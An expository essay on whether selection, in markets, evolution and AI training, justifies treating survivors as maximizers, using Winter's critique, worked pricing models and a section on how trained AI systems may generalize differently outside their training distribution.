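# What Selection Predicts About Behavior in New Situations: From Firms to AI

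## How selection is used to justify treating agents as maximizers

Selection is any process that keeps or strengthens some things and discards or weakens others according to how well they perform. Examples include competition among firms, biological evolution, and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In each field, people have used selection to justify the shortcut of describing whatever survives as if it were trying to maximize something, such as profit, offspring, or a score. An *as-if maximizer* behaves as a maximizer would, whatever process produces the behavior, so no one has to calculate anything. Other arguments lead to the same description. For instance, according to coherence arguments, an agent that avoids exploitation must act as if it were maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted value of its possible outcomes.

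If the selection argument works, an observer can predict what a firm, an animal or a machine will do by working out what would be best for it, without studying its internal workings. Researchers disagree about how widely such predictions apply. Selection takes place in a *selecting environment*, the range of conditions in which the behavior was tested and failure led to removal or correction. The economist Sidney Winter objected that survival in that environment supports predictions only about similar conditions. The argument he criticized arose from a dispute among economists over whether businesses maximize profit.

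### The complaint that managers do not calculate

In the textbook theory, a firm maximizes profit by thinking "at the margin". A bakery keeps baking as long as one more loaf adds more to its revenue than to its costs, and stops when the two amounts are equal. To follow this rule exactly, the baker would have to know how many loaves customers would buy at every price and how costs change with each extra loaf.

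In 1936 economists at Oxford formed a group that sent questionnaires to businessmen and then invited them to the university to discuss how they ran their firms, as Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu recount in *Average-cost pricing* (2015). R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published results from 38 firms in 1939. Many of these firms set prices by estimating the average cost of a unit at some normal level of output and adding a percentage, which economists call full-cost pricing. They made nothing resembling a marginal calculation. Hall and Hitch argued that producers cannot know their demand curves, and that such a rule of thumb could yield maximum profit only by accident. But Mongin notes in *The Marginalist Controversy* (1997) that the sample was unrepresentative, and that Hall and Hitch's explanation of rigid prices presupposed firms that do maximize profit.

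Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, made a similar complaint about employment in 1946. After a minimum wage took effect in the American South around 1940, some industries added more jobs there than in the North, even though Southern labor had become relatively more expensive. Lester asked companies how they reacted to a rise in their relative costs. Their most frequent answer was that they made production more efficient. Cutting output and employment, the standard competitive response, came last. Lester inferred from the most frequent answer that the firms had not been maximizing profits before the change, since a firm that was would already have made those improvements.

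Later surveys have supported Hall and Hitch's observation, though not their conclusion. Altomonte and colleagues asked more than 14,000 firms in seven European countries how they set prices. About 42 percent said they add a margin to total costs, 15 percent said they add one to variable costs, and most of the rest said the market fixes their prices. So among firms that add a margin, nearly three in four do what the Oxford businessmen described. These answers don't show whether the firms lose profit by pricing this way, and Altomonte and colleagues construct a case in which full-cost pricing is the best policy for a firm that must keep its risk of bankruptcy below some limit.

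### Friedman's answer

Milton Friedman replied to the early surveys in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He thought that asking managers how they decide was a poor way to test a theory of what they do. His best-known illustration is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly and calculates instantly. Nobody believes that he does this, but the prediction is credible because a player who could not somehow reach nearly the same results would not be an expert. Asked how he picks his shots, the player may say that he just figures it out, and Friedman considered a manager's statement that he prices at average cost about as informative.

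Friedman's example assumes that the billiard player is an expert, but it gives no reason to think that managers are experts too. To justify treating firms as maximizers, he turned to competition. "Let the apparent immediate determinant of business behavior be anything at all", he wrote, even habit or pure chance. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 introduction to a journal issue on the subject, presents this passage as the extreme form of the argument. He argued that firms whose habits happen to produce the behavior of a well-informed maximizer will prosper and acquire the means to expand. Other firms will lose resources and can stay open only if someone outside keeps supplying money. Eventually, the firms that remain behave like maximizers, and the economist can use the theory without caring how they reach their decisions.

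Friedman put more weight on the many past uses of the theory in which its implications had not failed than on selection. He conceded that this record was scattered and very hard to document, which makes it difficult for others to weigh. The selection argument is easier to state and examine, and *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) calls it the most prominent defense of the assumption that firms maximize profit.

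Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* proposed a more modest version of the argument three years before Friedman's essay. Alchian observed that a firm survives by making positive profits, which requires it to do better than its actual competitors but not better than every conceivable one, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf. On this view, competition favors the relatively good firms, and whether they come close to maximizing profits depends on which firms were competing.

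### One firm and a whole industry

Two claims are called the selection argument. The *firm-level claim* is that each surviving firm acts as a maximizer would. The *industry-level claim* is that an industry responds to events as if its firms were maximizers, regardless of what any particular firm does.

Fritz Machlup, Lester's chief opponent in the 1940s, defended only the industry-level claim. In his original reply he had compared the manager to a driver who overtakes a truck without computing speeds and distances. He returned to the comparison in *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup, 1967) because he thought readers had missed half of it. If fog comes down on a busy highway, a theory of sensible driving implies that traffic will slow, but not that any particular driver will. If only a few cars are on the road, all of them may belong to confident drivers who carry on as before. According to Machlup,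 price theory has the same limits. It can indicate which way the price of cotton textiles will move when wages rise, but not what the price will be. It supports at most a presumption about how one named corporation will respond, and further facts may overturn that presumption.

The industry-level claim can hold even when the firm-level claim fails. Alchian illustrated this with firms that never adapt. When conditions change, different firms flourish, so an economist can predict a change in the set of surviving firms even if no firm changes its behavior. Similarly, if travelers choose roads at random and only one road has gasoline stations, the only travelers who can keep going are those on that road.

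Selection can also leave only profit maximizers in business without producing the equilibrium that standard theory describes. Blume and Easley showed this with a model economy in which each firm can grow only out of its own earnings. If two owners are equally patient and one firm maximizes profit, it drives out a rival whose rate of return is consistently lower, which supports Friedman. But as earnings shift between firms using different technologies, output changes, which changes prices and the ranking of firms by profitability. If prices react strongly enough to output, the economy can cycle indefinitely and never settle into equilibrium. Adding investors to the model weakened the selection argument further, because investors with mistaken expectations could keep financing firms that do not maximize. Blume and Easley conclude that an earlier critic, Tjalling Koopmans, was right to worry.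 Koopmans had argued that if survival is the reason for believing in profit maximization, then "we should postulate that basis itself" and see what follows from it.

They tested whether the whole long-run path matches the theory, which is a stricter test than Machlup's, which covered only the direction of a change. Even so, the model shows that a population of maximizers need not behave the way economists usually infer it will.

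### From conditions met to conditions not yet met

Both claims depend on an easily overlooked premise, that whatever did well in the conditions it met will also do well in others. Friedman's essay gives economics the task of making "correct predictions about the consequences of any change in circumstances", a line that Conjectures and Refutations' *Milton Friedman’s Methodology Essay* (2020) quotes in a hostile review. Economists want to use the theory to predict the effects of taxes that do not exist yet and wage increases that have not happened. They need the premise because a firm's survival is evidence about circumstances that have already occurred.

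A small calculation brings out what that premise involves. A standard formula, which Mongin cites from Joan Robinson's work on monopoly, gives the most profitable price P for a firm with some power over its price:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

MC is marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, and e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. Suppose each loaf costs a bakery $2 to make, however many it bakes, and e is 5. The best price is then $2.50. A baker who has never seen the formula but always adds 25 percent to cost will also charge $2.50, and so will do as well as a maximizer.

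Suppose flour becomes more expensive and the cost of making a loaf rises to $2.40. The formula and the baker's habit of adding 25 percent both give a price of $3.00, so an economist who treated the baker as a maximizer would have predicted it exactly. Suppose instead that the cost stays at $2 but a rival shop closes, customers have fewer places to go, and e drops to 3. The best price is again $3.00, but the baker still charges $2.50. Years of success at the old elasticity were equally good evidence that the baker maximizes and that the baker just adds 25 percent, because both rules give the same price unless the elasticity changes.

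Real firms are less rigid than this baker. Mongin reports that Richard Heflebower, whose 1952 conference paper persuaded most American economists that full-cost pricing was compatible with the theory, found that markups rose and fell roughly in step with demand over the business cycle, which is some evidence that firms adjust to more than their costs. But Heflebower did not check whether markups moved by the amount the formula requires, and established firms had been through business cycles before.

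Friedman regarded a statement of the circumstances in which a hypothesis works as an essential part of the hypothesis. The law for bodies falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather. But the selection argument, as he gave it, does not include such a statement. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, asks for a theory of the firm that economists could use to determine when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption.

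### Training as a form of selection

The same inference appears in arguments about AI. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many cases, scores the results and changes the settings slightly to improve the score. This strengthens whatever in the network contributes to high scores and weakens whatever lowers them.

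Training usually adjusts one system in many small steps, whereas a market acts on a population of rival firms, some of which expand while others shrink or close.

In this respect training has more in common with Friedman's billiard player than with his firms. Evonomics, an online economics magazine, classes the player as a case of individual learning and the firms as a case of cultural evolution, while treating both as selection processes whose products only look as if they had solved an optimization problem. The mathematics of the two kinds of process is also close. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points to an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

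Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

The left side is the change in a population's average traits over a generation. On the right, W̄ is average fitness, ∇ ln W̄ is the direction of trait change that would raise the logarithm of average fitness most steeply, and G describes the available heritable variation. Under this equation, evolution climbs a fitness slope, much as a training algorithm climbs the slope of its score. In both cases, the slope is determined by the conditions that the population or network is actually in.

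A driving program can illustrate four machine learning terms that recur in this subject. Suppose a company trains the program on dry roads in clear daylight.

- The *reward* is the number that the training process assigns to what the program does: perhaps a point for every kilometer covered and a large deduction for every collision.
- The program's *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, here from camera images and speed readings to steering and braking.
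- The *training distribution* is the range of situations that come up in training, together with how often each one comes up. It is the selecting environment of a trained system.
- A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. For this program, Machlup's fog would be one.

Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explain how it resembles selection in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025. In their example, a robot has a circuit that makes it more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash leads to high reward, training strengthens the circuit, which gives it more influence on the robot's later behavior. The post also describes AI systems as having motivations, with much the same proviso that Friedman attached to his description of firms.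 Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to summarize and predict behavior, without implying anything about the mechanism inside.

A forecast about one trained AI system corresponds to a claim about one firm, which Machlup declined to make. He could expect the oddities of individual drivers to average out in heavy traffic. A forecast about a single AI system can't rely on this, even if there are a thousand copies, because the copies share the same oddities. The inference from conditions already met to conditions not yet met therefore has to hold for that particular system. In the follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen warns that very similar behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on what motivated it. The driving program shows how this could happen even without motives. One version might have learned to brake when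 the tail lights ahead grow brighter, and another when the gap to the next car closes. On clear days the two signals nearly always occur together, so both versions would earn about the same reward. In fog the lights may be visible when the gap is not, so the two versions could behave differently, and the company could not tell from the clear-day rewards which one it had built.

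## Why many different rules survive the same selection

A driving program can earn the same reward with either of two braking habits, and a bakery can earn the same profit with either of two pricing habits. Sidney Winter based his objection to Friedman on this possibility, in work he began around 1959 for his doctoral thesis at Yale. Friedman had described the selection of firms in a few sentences. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, replaced them with simple mathematical models of an industry in which some firms grow and others shrink. Half a century later, Winter summarized the result by saying that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned.

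Winter later developed the objection with Richard Nelson. Chapter 6 of their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) contains a model simple enough to work through by hand. It depends on a distinction Winter had drawn in his thesis between a firm's actions and the rule that produces them.

### Rules and actions

Alchian argued that competition would sort firms even if they behaved at random. Edith Penrose, an economist who distrusted analogies with biology, objected in 1952 that random behavior and selection are incompatible. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, takes her argument to imply that selection needs some continuity in what firms do. If shops set their prices by rolling dice every month, a shop's losses in March don't predict how it will price in April, so its closure does nothing to make the remaining shops' prices more sensible. Winter agreed, writing in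 1975 that without a causal link between one generation's characteristics and the next, "there could be no natural selection and no evolution".

In Winter's account, continuity comes from *rules of action*, such as rules for setting prices or deciding how much to invest. A firm can keep the same rule while its actions change. The baker who always adds 25 percent to cost raises the price whenever flour becomes more expensive. Nelson and Winter later called these rules "routines" and included routines for modifying other routines. Evidence that real firms adapt therefore does not count against Winter's account, since they may be adapting by rule.

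A firm's rules persist, but its profits depend on its actions. Tokumaru points out that someone who repeatedly sees a firm do A cannot tell whether its rule is "if B occurs, do A" or "if C occurs, do A". If B and C have always occurred together, the two rules have earned the same profits, so competition has not favored one over the other.

The thesis turned this into a model. Firms in an industry follow various rules for choosing output and prices, and at least some follow the profit-maximizing rule. Profit here means what is left after all costs, including the return the owners could have earned by investing elsewhere. Firms with positive profits reinvest them and grow, firms with losses shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry may then reach a *selection equilibrium*, a state in which every remaining firm breaks even, so firms following one rule no longer grow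 faster than firms following another. In Winter's illustration, three rules survive, and only one is the maximizing rule. The other two lead to the same action at the equilibrium price, so the firms that follow them do just as well.

In 1951, the economist Stephen Enke accepted Alchian's point that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors, but he thought that active competition would eventually leave only firms that had "managed, almost or completely, to optimize their position", whether by luck or skill. In Winter's model, Enke is right about the survivors' actions at the equilibrium price, but nothing follows about their rules, which an economist needs to know to predict what the firms will do at another price.

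### Which rules can survive

In Nelson and Winter's model, every firm owns some productive capacity and follows a fixed rule for how much of it to use at each price. A firm has two kinds of cost. Its variable cost, c for each unit produced, covers things like materials and wages, and the firm avoids it by not producing. Its capital cost, r for each unit of capacity, is due whether or not the machines run. If P is the price of the product and u(P) is the fraction of its capacity that the firm uses at that price, then its profit per unit of capacity is:

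(P − c) u(P) − r

A firm adds capacity when its profit is positive and loses capacity when its profit is negative. Growing capacity puts more of the product on the market, which lowers the price until the most profitable firms only break even. If some of those firms use all of their capacity, this happens when P equals c + r.

Suppose the variable cost is 6 and the capital cost is 4, so that the price settles at 10. A firm that uses only 90 percent of its capacity at this price earns 3.6 per unit of capacity, but each unit costs 4, so the firm loses 0.4 per unit and shrinks. To survive, a firm must use all of its capacity at a price of 10, and that is all it has to do. Its survival doesn't depend on what it would do at a price of 9 or 7, because the price is 10.

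Nelson and Winter call a rule *eligible* if it does as well as the optimal rule in the conditions that selection produces. Machine learning researchers have a similar concept, underspecification, for learned systems that score equally well in training and differ elsewhere. Two eligible rules are especially important for the dispute with Friedman:

- The optimal rule is to produce whenever the price exceeds the variable cost of 6. At a price of 7, a firm loses 3 on every unit it makes, but it would lose 4 on every unit of capacity it left idle.
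- Full-cost pricing, in this model, is the rule of producing only when the price covers the full cost of 10. It resembles what the businessmen interviewed at Oxford said they did.

At a price of 10, both types of firm run at full capacity, break even and stay the same size. The industry can remain in this state indefinitely with any mix of the two, including one with no maximizers.

The market also cannot select a firm that maximizes profit if no such firm exists (Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Suppose every firm in the example leaves a fifth of its capacity idle whatever the price. Firms then break even when (P − 6) × 0.8 equals 4, which happens at a price of 11. The industry settles there, as in Alchian's race where all the runners loaf, and the surviving firms do not even act as maximizers would. This lasts until a firm enters that runs at full capacity. That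 firm would earn a profit of 1 on every unit and expand, and the price would fall to 10.

### What happens when demand falls

To see how the two eligible rules lead to different behavior, suppose that buyers want 200 − 10P units when the price is P. The industry has a capacity of 100, so at a price of 10 buyers want exactly what the firms can make. Then demand falls to 180 − 10P, perhaps because of a recession. Capacity takes time to adjust, so it stays at 100 for now.

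If all the firms follow the optimal rule, they keep producing 100 units, because they can sell that much at a price of 8, which is above their variable cost of 6. If they all follow full-cost pricing, none will sell for less than 10. Buyers want only 80 units at that price, so the firms idle capacity until output falls to about 80, and the price stays near 10.

An economist who assumed these firms were maximizers because they had survived would have predicted that the price would fall by a fifth and output would not change. In the industry with full-cost pricing, output falls by a fifth and the price does not change. Machlup expected the theory to predict only the direction of a change, but here it would be wrong even about which quantity changes.

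Full-cost pricing is not obviously a mistake. After demand falls, the maximizers lose 200 as a group, while the full-cost firms lose only 80 because they keep the price up by leaving machines idle. But any one full-cost firm could do better by running its idle machines, since each extra unit would sell for 10, which is 4 more than it costs to make. A maximizer would run them, and if all the firms did, the price would fall to 8.

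Full-cost pricing is one of many eligible rules that are not optimal. Another is to run at full capacity at any price, even when the price does not cover the cost of materials. For each rule, the table shows the output and price that would result if every firm in the industry followed it.

| Demand | Optimal rule | Full-cost pricing | Always run at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom: 220 − 10P | 100 units at 12 | 100 units at 12 | 100 units at 12 |
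| Original: 200 − 10P | 100 units at 10 | 100 units at 10 | 100 units at 10 |
| Mild slump: 180 − 10P | 100 units at 8 | 80 units at 10 | 100 units at 8 |
| Deep slump: 150 − 10P | 90 units at 6 | 50 units at 10 | 100 units at 5 |

The rules all lead to the same action in a boom, so any number of booms would provide no evidence about which rule a firm follows. A mild slump separates full-cost pricing from the optimal rule, but not the optimal rule from always running at full capacity. Only a slump deep enough to push the price below variable cost separates those two. A varied history is therefore better evidence than a calm one, but only if it included conditions in which the rules in question would have led to different actions.

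The example also counts against the claim that an industry responds as if its firms were maximizers even if some are not. Suppose maximizers own half of the capacity when the mild slump begins. Buyers want 80 units at a price of 10. The maximizers produce 50 and the full-cost firms sell the other 30, so the price stays at 10. It stays there for any maximizer share up to 80 percent. It falls to 9 if maximizers own 90 percent, and to 8, as the theory predicts, only if they own everything. Competition before the slump does not raise their share, because every firm is breaking even.

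Taxes work the same way. Suppose demand returns to its original level and the government introduces a tax of 1 on each unit produced, raising the variable cost to 7 and the full cost to 11. Maximizers still sell 100 units at 10 and absorb the whole tax. Full-cost firms charge 11, so buyers take only 90 units and pay the whole tax on each. A government could not tell from the firms' past survival who would bear the tax in its first year.

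Nelson and Winter objected to predictions of this kind, about what happens after an equilibrium is disturbed. They saw no reason to expect behavior that survived past selection to suit conditions that had not occurred repeatedly during that selection. Repetition matters because one bad year may not remove any firm. If demand stays low, losses will gradually reduce capacity to 80 under either rule, and the price will end up at 10. In an industry with both types of firm, a slump also restarts selection, since full-cost firms bear the cost of the idle machines. But according to Tokumaru, the thesis held that the environment would have to change radically, and stay changed for long enough, before competition removed the firms with non-optimal rules. Winter thought it quite uncertain whether real markets meet these conditions.

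The example so far assumes that the optimal rule costs nothing to follow. If it does cost something, selection in calm conditions can work against it. Suppose a firm needs detailed accounts to separate its variable costs from its capital costs, and these accounts add 0.1 to the cost of each unit. At a price of 10, the firm loses 0.1 per unit and slowly shrinks, while firms that follow a cruder rule break even. A long enough calm period would remove the firms best prepared for a slump. How often this happens depends on how much the optimal rule costs to follow and how long calm periods last, and the model does not determine either.

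### Whether the model supports Friedman

Jack Vromen, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Economic Evolution* (1995) that the model, which has been used to criticize Friedman, supports him more than that use suggests. At equilibrium, every surviving firm does what a maximizer would do, which is all Friedman's as-if claim requires. A full-cost firm that runs at full capacity when the price is 10 satisfies it. Blume and Easley similarly read the model as one in which the "as if" hypothesis correctly describes how firms behave in the long run.

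Vromen's criticism succeeds against anyone who thinks Winter showed that selection gives the theory no support. Competition among firms with all kinds of rules is a good explanation of why the price in a settled industry is close to the cost of production, and it does not require anyone to calculate. But Friedman also wanted the theory to predict what happens when circumstances change, and the equilibrium result does not help with that until selection has had time to work again. Both sides can accept the same model and disagree about whether it vindicates Friedman, because they want it to support different predictions.

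The disagreement also affects what counts as evidence. Winter complains that economists credit the standard theory with successes that have "zero power to discriminate" between it and its rivals. His example is the challenge to look for hundred-dollar bills on the sidewalk. The theory correctly predicts that there will be none, but so does any other theory in which people pick up money they see. A price of 10 in the pricing example is the same kind of evidence. Maximizers and full-cost firms both lead to it, so observing it should not make anyone more confident in one rule than in the other. Winter would accept such predictions but interpret them differently. To learn which rule the firms follow, an economist would have to look at a slump or at the firms' internal procedures, and Friedman regarded looking at procedures as a poor way to test the theory.

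Even the support that Vromen identifies depends on the industry reaching equilibrium and on the model's simplifications. In the model, firms' costs are fixed and all firms have access to the same technology. Blume and Easley note that this structure guarantees one type of firm is fittest throughout. The thesis had already considered what could go wrong without that guarantee. If enough new firms with an inferior rule keep entering an industry, they can dominate it even though each tends to fail. And if a few firms happen upon the most profitable action and expand, their expansion may change the prices of their inputs, and they may not be the most profitable firms at the new prices.

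Penrose had raised a broader version of this second problem. Firms try to change their environment as well as survive in it, so a forecast of who will survive has to include all the reactions that a change sets off. She thought economists knew far too little about those reactions to make one. Nelson and Winter acknowledged, as one of the "less obvious snags", that the ranking of rules by profitability may vary with market conditions, but they did not work out the consequences for an economy in which all prices can move. Blume and Easley did so in their 2002 model and found that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

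Competition also acts on whole firms, which follow many rules at once. Winter pointed out in a 1991 essay that a very good solution to one of a firm's problems can make up for blunders elsewhere, and that the replication of successful firms can spread the blunders along with the advantages. Suppose that firms in the capacity model can have different costs, and that one firm has found a process that lowers its variable cost from 6 to 5 but leaves a fifth of its machines idle for unrelated reasons. At a price of 10 it earns 5 × 0.8 = 4 on each unit of capacity, which exactly covers its capital cost. It survives alongside efficiently run competitors, even though it would earn more by using all of its machines. Its survival does not show that it uses its capacity as a maximizer would, even at the price at which selection took place.

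Tokumaru applies this reasoning to economists who assume that inefficient arrangements disappear and use that assumption to explain how companies are organized. Oliver Williamson, for example, argued that competition tends to favor forms of organization that keep down the costs of making and enforcing agreements. But a company that saves on these costs by buying parts from outside suppliers may also improve its technology more slowly. If a rival has more expensive arrangements but better methods of improving its technology, it is not clear which company will survive. Williamson expected competition to sort the more efficient arrangements from the less efficient over five or ten years, but he allowed that weak selection could leave poor ones in place.

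### What a firm would have to maximize

In the capacity model, maximizing has a clear meaning because each rule gives a definite profit at each price. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, extends Winter's critique by arguing that rational or maximizing behavior has no obvious or simple meaning in an evolutionary setting. One difficulty is that when profits are partly random, a firm can maximize its average profit, its growth or its chance of survival, and these goals can require different behavior.

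A rule that maximizes average wealth can be a poor rule for survival. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 percent of the time, and a gambler can repeatedly bet any part of his money on heads at even odds. Betting everything on each toss gives the highest average wealth, which grows by 20 percent per toss. But a single tails ruins him, and his chance of having any money left after 20 tosses is about 1 in 27,000. The high average comes from the rare cases in which he wins every toss. The Kelly rule, published in 1956, instead maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth. Under this rule, he bets a fifth of his money each time. His wealth then grows by about 2 percent per toss in the long run, and he is never ruined. If many gamblers played, those still playing after a few hundred tosses would almost certainly not be the ones who had maximized average wealth.

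Something similar can happen to firms. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 analysis by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, in which a firm's owners decide how much of its earnings to keep and how much to pay out as dividends. Owners who want to maximize the expected value of their dividends will let the firm's reserves rise only to a certain level, so a long enough series of losses will bankrupt it. The rules that give the best chance of surviving differ from those that maximize expected profit, so a market with random profits need not select for the behavior that the theory assumes.

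Results about investors are more mixed. In a 1992 model, Blume and Easley found that the market favors whoever has the highest expected growth rate of their share of total wealth. Investors who are fully rational by economists' standards may not aim to maximize that rate, and investors whose rules are inconsistent with rationality can drive them out. Later work was more favorable to Friedman. If people are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible future outcome, the survivors are the investors with correct beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk. This conclusion can fail when some of those trades are unavailable. Optimists may then bid up the price of an asset so far that investors with correct beliefs sensibly spend more now and save less, which shrinks their share of wealth.

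In 1986, the economist Ulrich Witt simulated firms facing unexpected changes in demand. Tokumaru reports that the profit-maximizing firms were the most profitable but were less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers had chosen almost exactly the best scale for the demand they expected, which left them too little margin when demand changed.

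## What happens when market conditions change

In the capacity model, competition doesn't select between firms' rules until a slump, when firms with the costlier rule start to lose money. Economists can use this to reply to Winter. They can argue that when conditions change, the firms that happen to suit the new ones will grow and the rest will shrink, until the industry again behaves as if its firms were maximizers. If the reply is right, the maximizing assumption fails only for a while after each change. How long it fails, and whether the industry ends up where maximizers would have taken it, depends on which rules are available for selection to act on.

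### Selection among firms that never adapt

In Alchian's example, travelers choose roads at random, and only those on the road with gasoline can keep going. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the travelers stranded there can drive on, and those on the old road run out. An observer sees a new pattern of traffic even though nobody has changed route.

Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Even if every businessman told an interviewer that he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise, firms that already use less labor relative to machinery would have lower costs than their rivals after a wage increase. As those firms gained market share, the industry's average use of labor would fall. Alchian thought this showed how standard economics could account for the facts that Lester and Machlup had argued over.

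An example with numbers shows both the strength of the argument and its limit. Suppose there are three ways to make a product:

| Method | Labor per unit | Machinery per unit | Cost at $10 an hour | Cost at $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | $20.00 | $40.00 | $44.00 |
| B | 1 hour | $30.00 | $40.00 | $42.00 |
| C | 0.5 hours | $35.50 | $40.50 | $41.50 |

At a wage of $10, competition holds the price at $40. Firms using A and B break even, and firms using C lose 50 cents a unit and disappear. If A and B each account for half of the output, a unit takes 1.5 hours of labor on average. Then the wage rises to $12. Firms using A now have higher costs than firms using B and gradually shrink, the price settles at $42, and labor falls to 1 hour per unit. The theory of the maximizing firm correctly predicts that labor use will fall, but maximizers would have switched to C, which would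 have cut labor to half an hour per unit. No firm was using C when the wage rose, because firms that used it had been driven out at the old wage.

The story of the travelers makes this problem easy to miss, because stranded travelers wait beside the road, ready to move as soon as gasoline arrives. When a firm goes bankrupt, its staff usually find other jobs, and its methods may be lost. Alchian said that his example needed only "a set of varied, risk-taking" travelers, but a long period of stable conditions can remove the variety needed when conditions next change.

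Firms can create new variety by experimenting or copying one another imperfectly. Alchian doubted that either would reliably lead to the best action. He compared a firm that improves by small steps to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can reach the top of one rock but may have to climb down before it can reach the top of the mound. Improvement is even harder when the environment changes, because a firm learns little from one trial, and more trials help only if conditions stay stable long enough to make the results comparable. If a bakery raises its price in the month that a rival closes, its profit may rise even though raising the price was a mistake.

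Luck also affects which firms survive. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A business that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck. Alchian ended by warning that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' responses to a change will converge on the choices they would have made with perfect foresight.

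### Predictions that come from the budget

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that some standard predictions hold without any selection, because a change in prices alters what people can afford. Suppose many households each divide $100 between bread and everything else completely at random. On average they spend $50 on bread, which buys 25 loaves at $2 each. If the price doubles to $4, the same $50 buys 12.5 loaves. In general, households with income M buy an average of M/(2p) loaves at price p, so demand falls as the price rises, even though nobody has weighed bread against anything else. Households that always repeat last week's shopping also have to change if they can no longer pay for it. Becker extended the argument to firms, which cannot run losses forever.

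This works faster than Alchian's mechanism and doesn't require households to differ, but it predicts only the direction of the response. Households that maximize and regard bread as a necessity might cut back from 25 loaves to 24. The argument is also weaker for firms, because a firm with reserves or a patient lender can keep losing money for years, while a household with no credit runs out of money within the week.

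Nelson and Winter found that their evolutionary theory usually predicts the same direction of change as textbook theory. In the chapter after the capacity model in their 1982 book, they split an industry's response to a more expensive input, such as oil, into parts. Some firms already have rules that depend on the price of oil, and these firms may cut their use at once. Firms that search for new methods will tend to keep those that save oil, since these now save more money. Firms that already use little oil grow relative to the others. Search and selection usually both reduce oil use, even if firms' existing rules don't respond to the price.

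An economist who only wants to know whether oil use will fall can therefore assume that firms maximize profit and will usually be right. Nelson and Winter's theory differs from the standard one on how much oil use will fall, how quickly, and which firms will account for the drop.

### Maximization as a description of settled behavior

Robert Lucas, whose work helped put optimizing agents at the center of macroeconomics, defended the maximizing assumption by limiting its scope. *Adaptive Behavior and Economic Theory* (Lucas, 1986) describes people as following decision rules that they revise by trial and error. In this account, economics studies the rules that remain once further experience leads to little revision. Maximization describes those settled rules, and how people arrive at them is mostly a matter for psychology. Lucas had attached a similar condition to his 1978 theory of asset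 prices. He expected fairly crude use of hindsight to bring people close to the theory's predictions, provided the physical environment was "reasonably stationary".

Winter's comment in the same volume set out the usual defense of maximization as a chain of claims, one of which is that people and firms repeatedly face the same or very similar choices. If that claim is false, it doesn't follow that they will have found and taken every opportunity to do better. Winter accepted that practice produces competence. He and Nelson had based their own theory on what Winter later called "the specialized excellence that resides in the habits and skills of experienced individuals", rather than on an all-purpose ability to calculate. So Winter and Lucas attached nearly the same condition to the maximizing assumption, but disagreed about how much of what economists want to predict meets it.

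Other economists studied the process that Lucas had set aside. They built models in which people forecast prices with a statistical rule and update it as data arrive, and asked whether the economy approaches a state in which forecasts are as good as they can be. In many of the models it does, but convergence is not guaranteed. *Learning to optimize* (2016) describes this work as an answer to the complaint that such accurate forecasts are unrealistic. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley constructed a game, similar to rock, paper, scissors, in which players who keep responding to each other's past moves never settle down. The best evidence on whether real firms settle down, and how soon, comes from markets that were new to everyone in them.

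### A new market in Britain

Britain's electricity grid must keep the frequency of its current close to 50 cycles per second. When supply and demand differ, the grid's operator, National Grid, takes control of some generators and adjusts their output within seconds. Until November 2005, power companies had to provide this service, called frequency response, at a fixed price of about £1.70 per megawatt-hour. After that, they named their own prices every month. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) follows the market for its first six years. For the first three and a half, demand and costs were fairly stable. The companies already knew the technology but had no experience of bidding against one another, so changes in their bids probably reflect learning.

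National Grid had opposed the reform, arguing that prices would rise because regulations required it to buy a certain amount whatever the cost. It predicted this from incentives alone, before anyone had placed a bid, and prices did rise, doubling within a year.

Price movements were harder to predict. The average price rose from £3.10 to £7.20 by February 2007, fell to £4.80 by May 2009, and stayed between £4.30 and £5.10 for the remaining two and a half years. In the first phase, some companies bid so high that they priced themselves out of the market, while others left their bids unchanged for months. A manager at Drax, the largest seller, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". Drax hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its revenue from frequency response more than tripled within a year. Late in 2007, it raised its bid for two months, saw that no rival followed, and lowered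 it again.

The standard way to predict such a market is to compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids in which each company earns as much as it can given what the others bid. Doraszelski and colleagues compared this with learning models, in which companies expect rivals to bid roughly as they have recently, estimate from past data how sensitive National Grid is to price, and then choose the most profitable bid. While prices were falling, the equilibrium model's prediction of the monthly average price was off by £0.53 on average, and the best learning model's by £0.27. After prices had settled, the errors were £0.17 and £0.15. They did not try to fit the first phase because neither kind of model could account for it.

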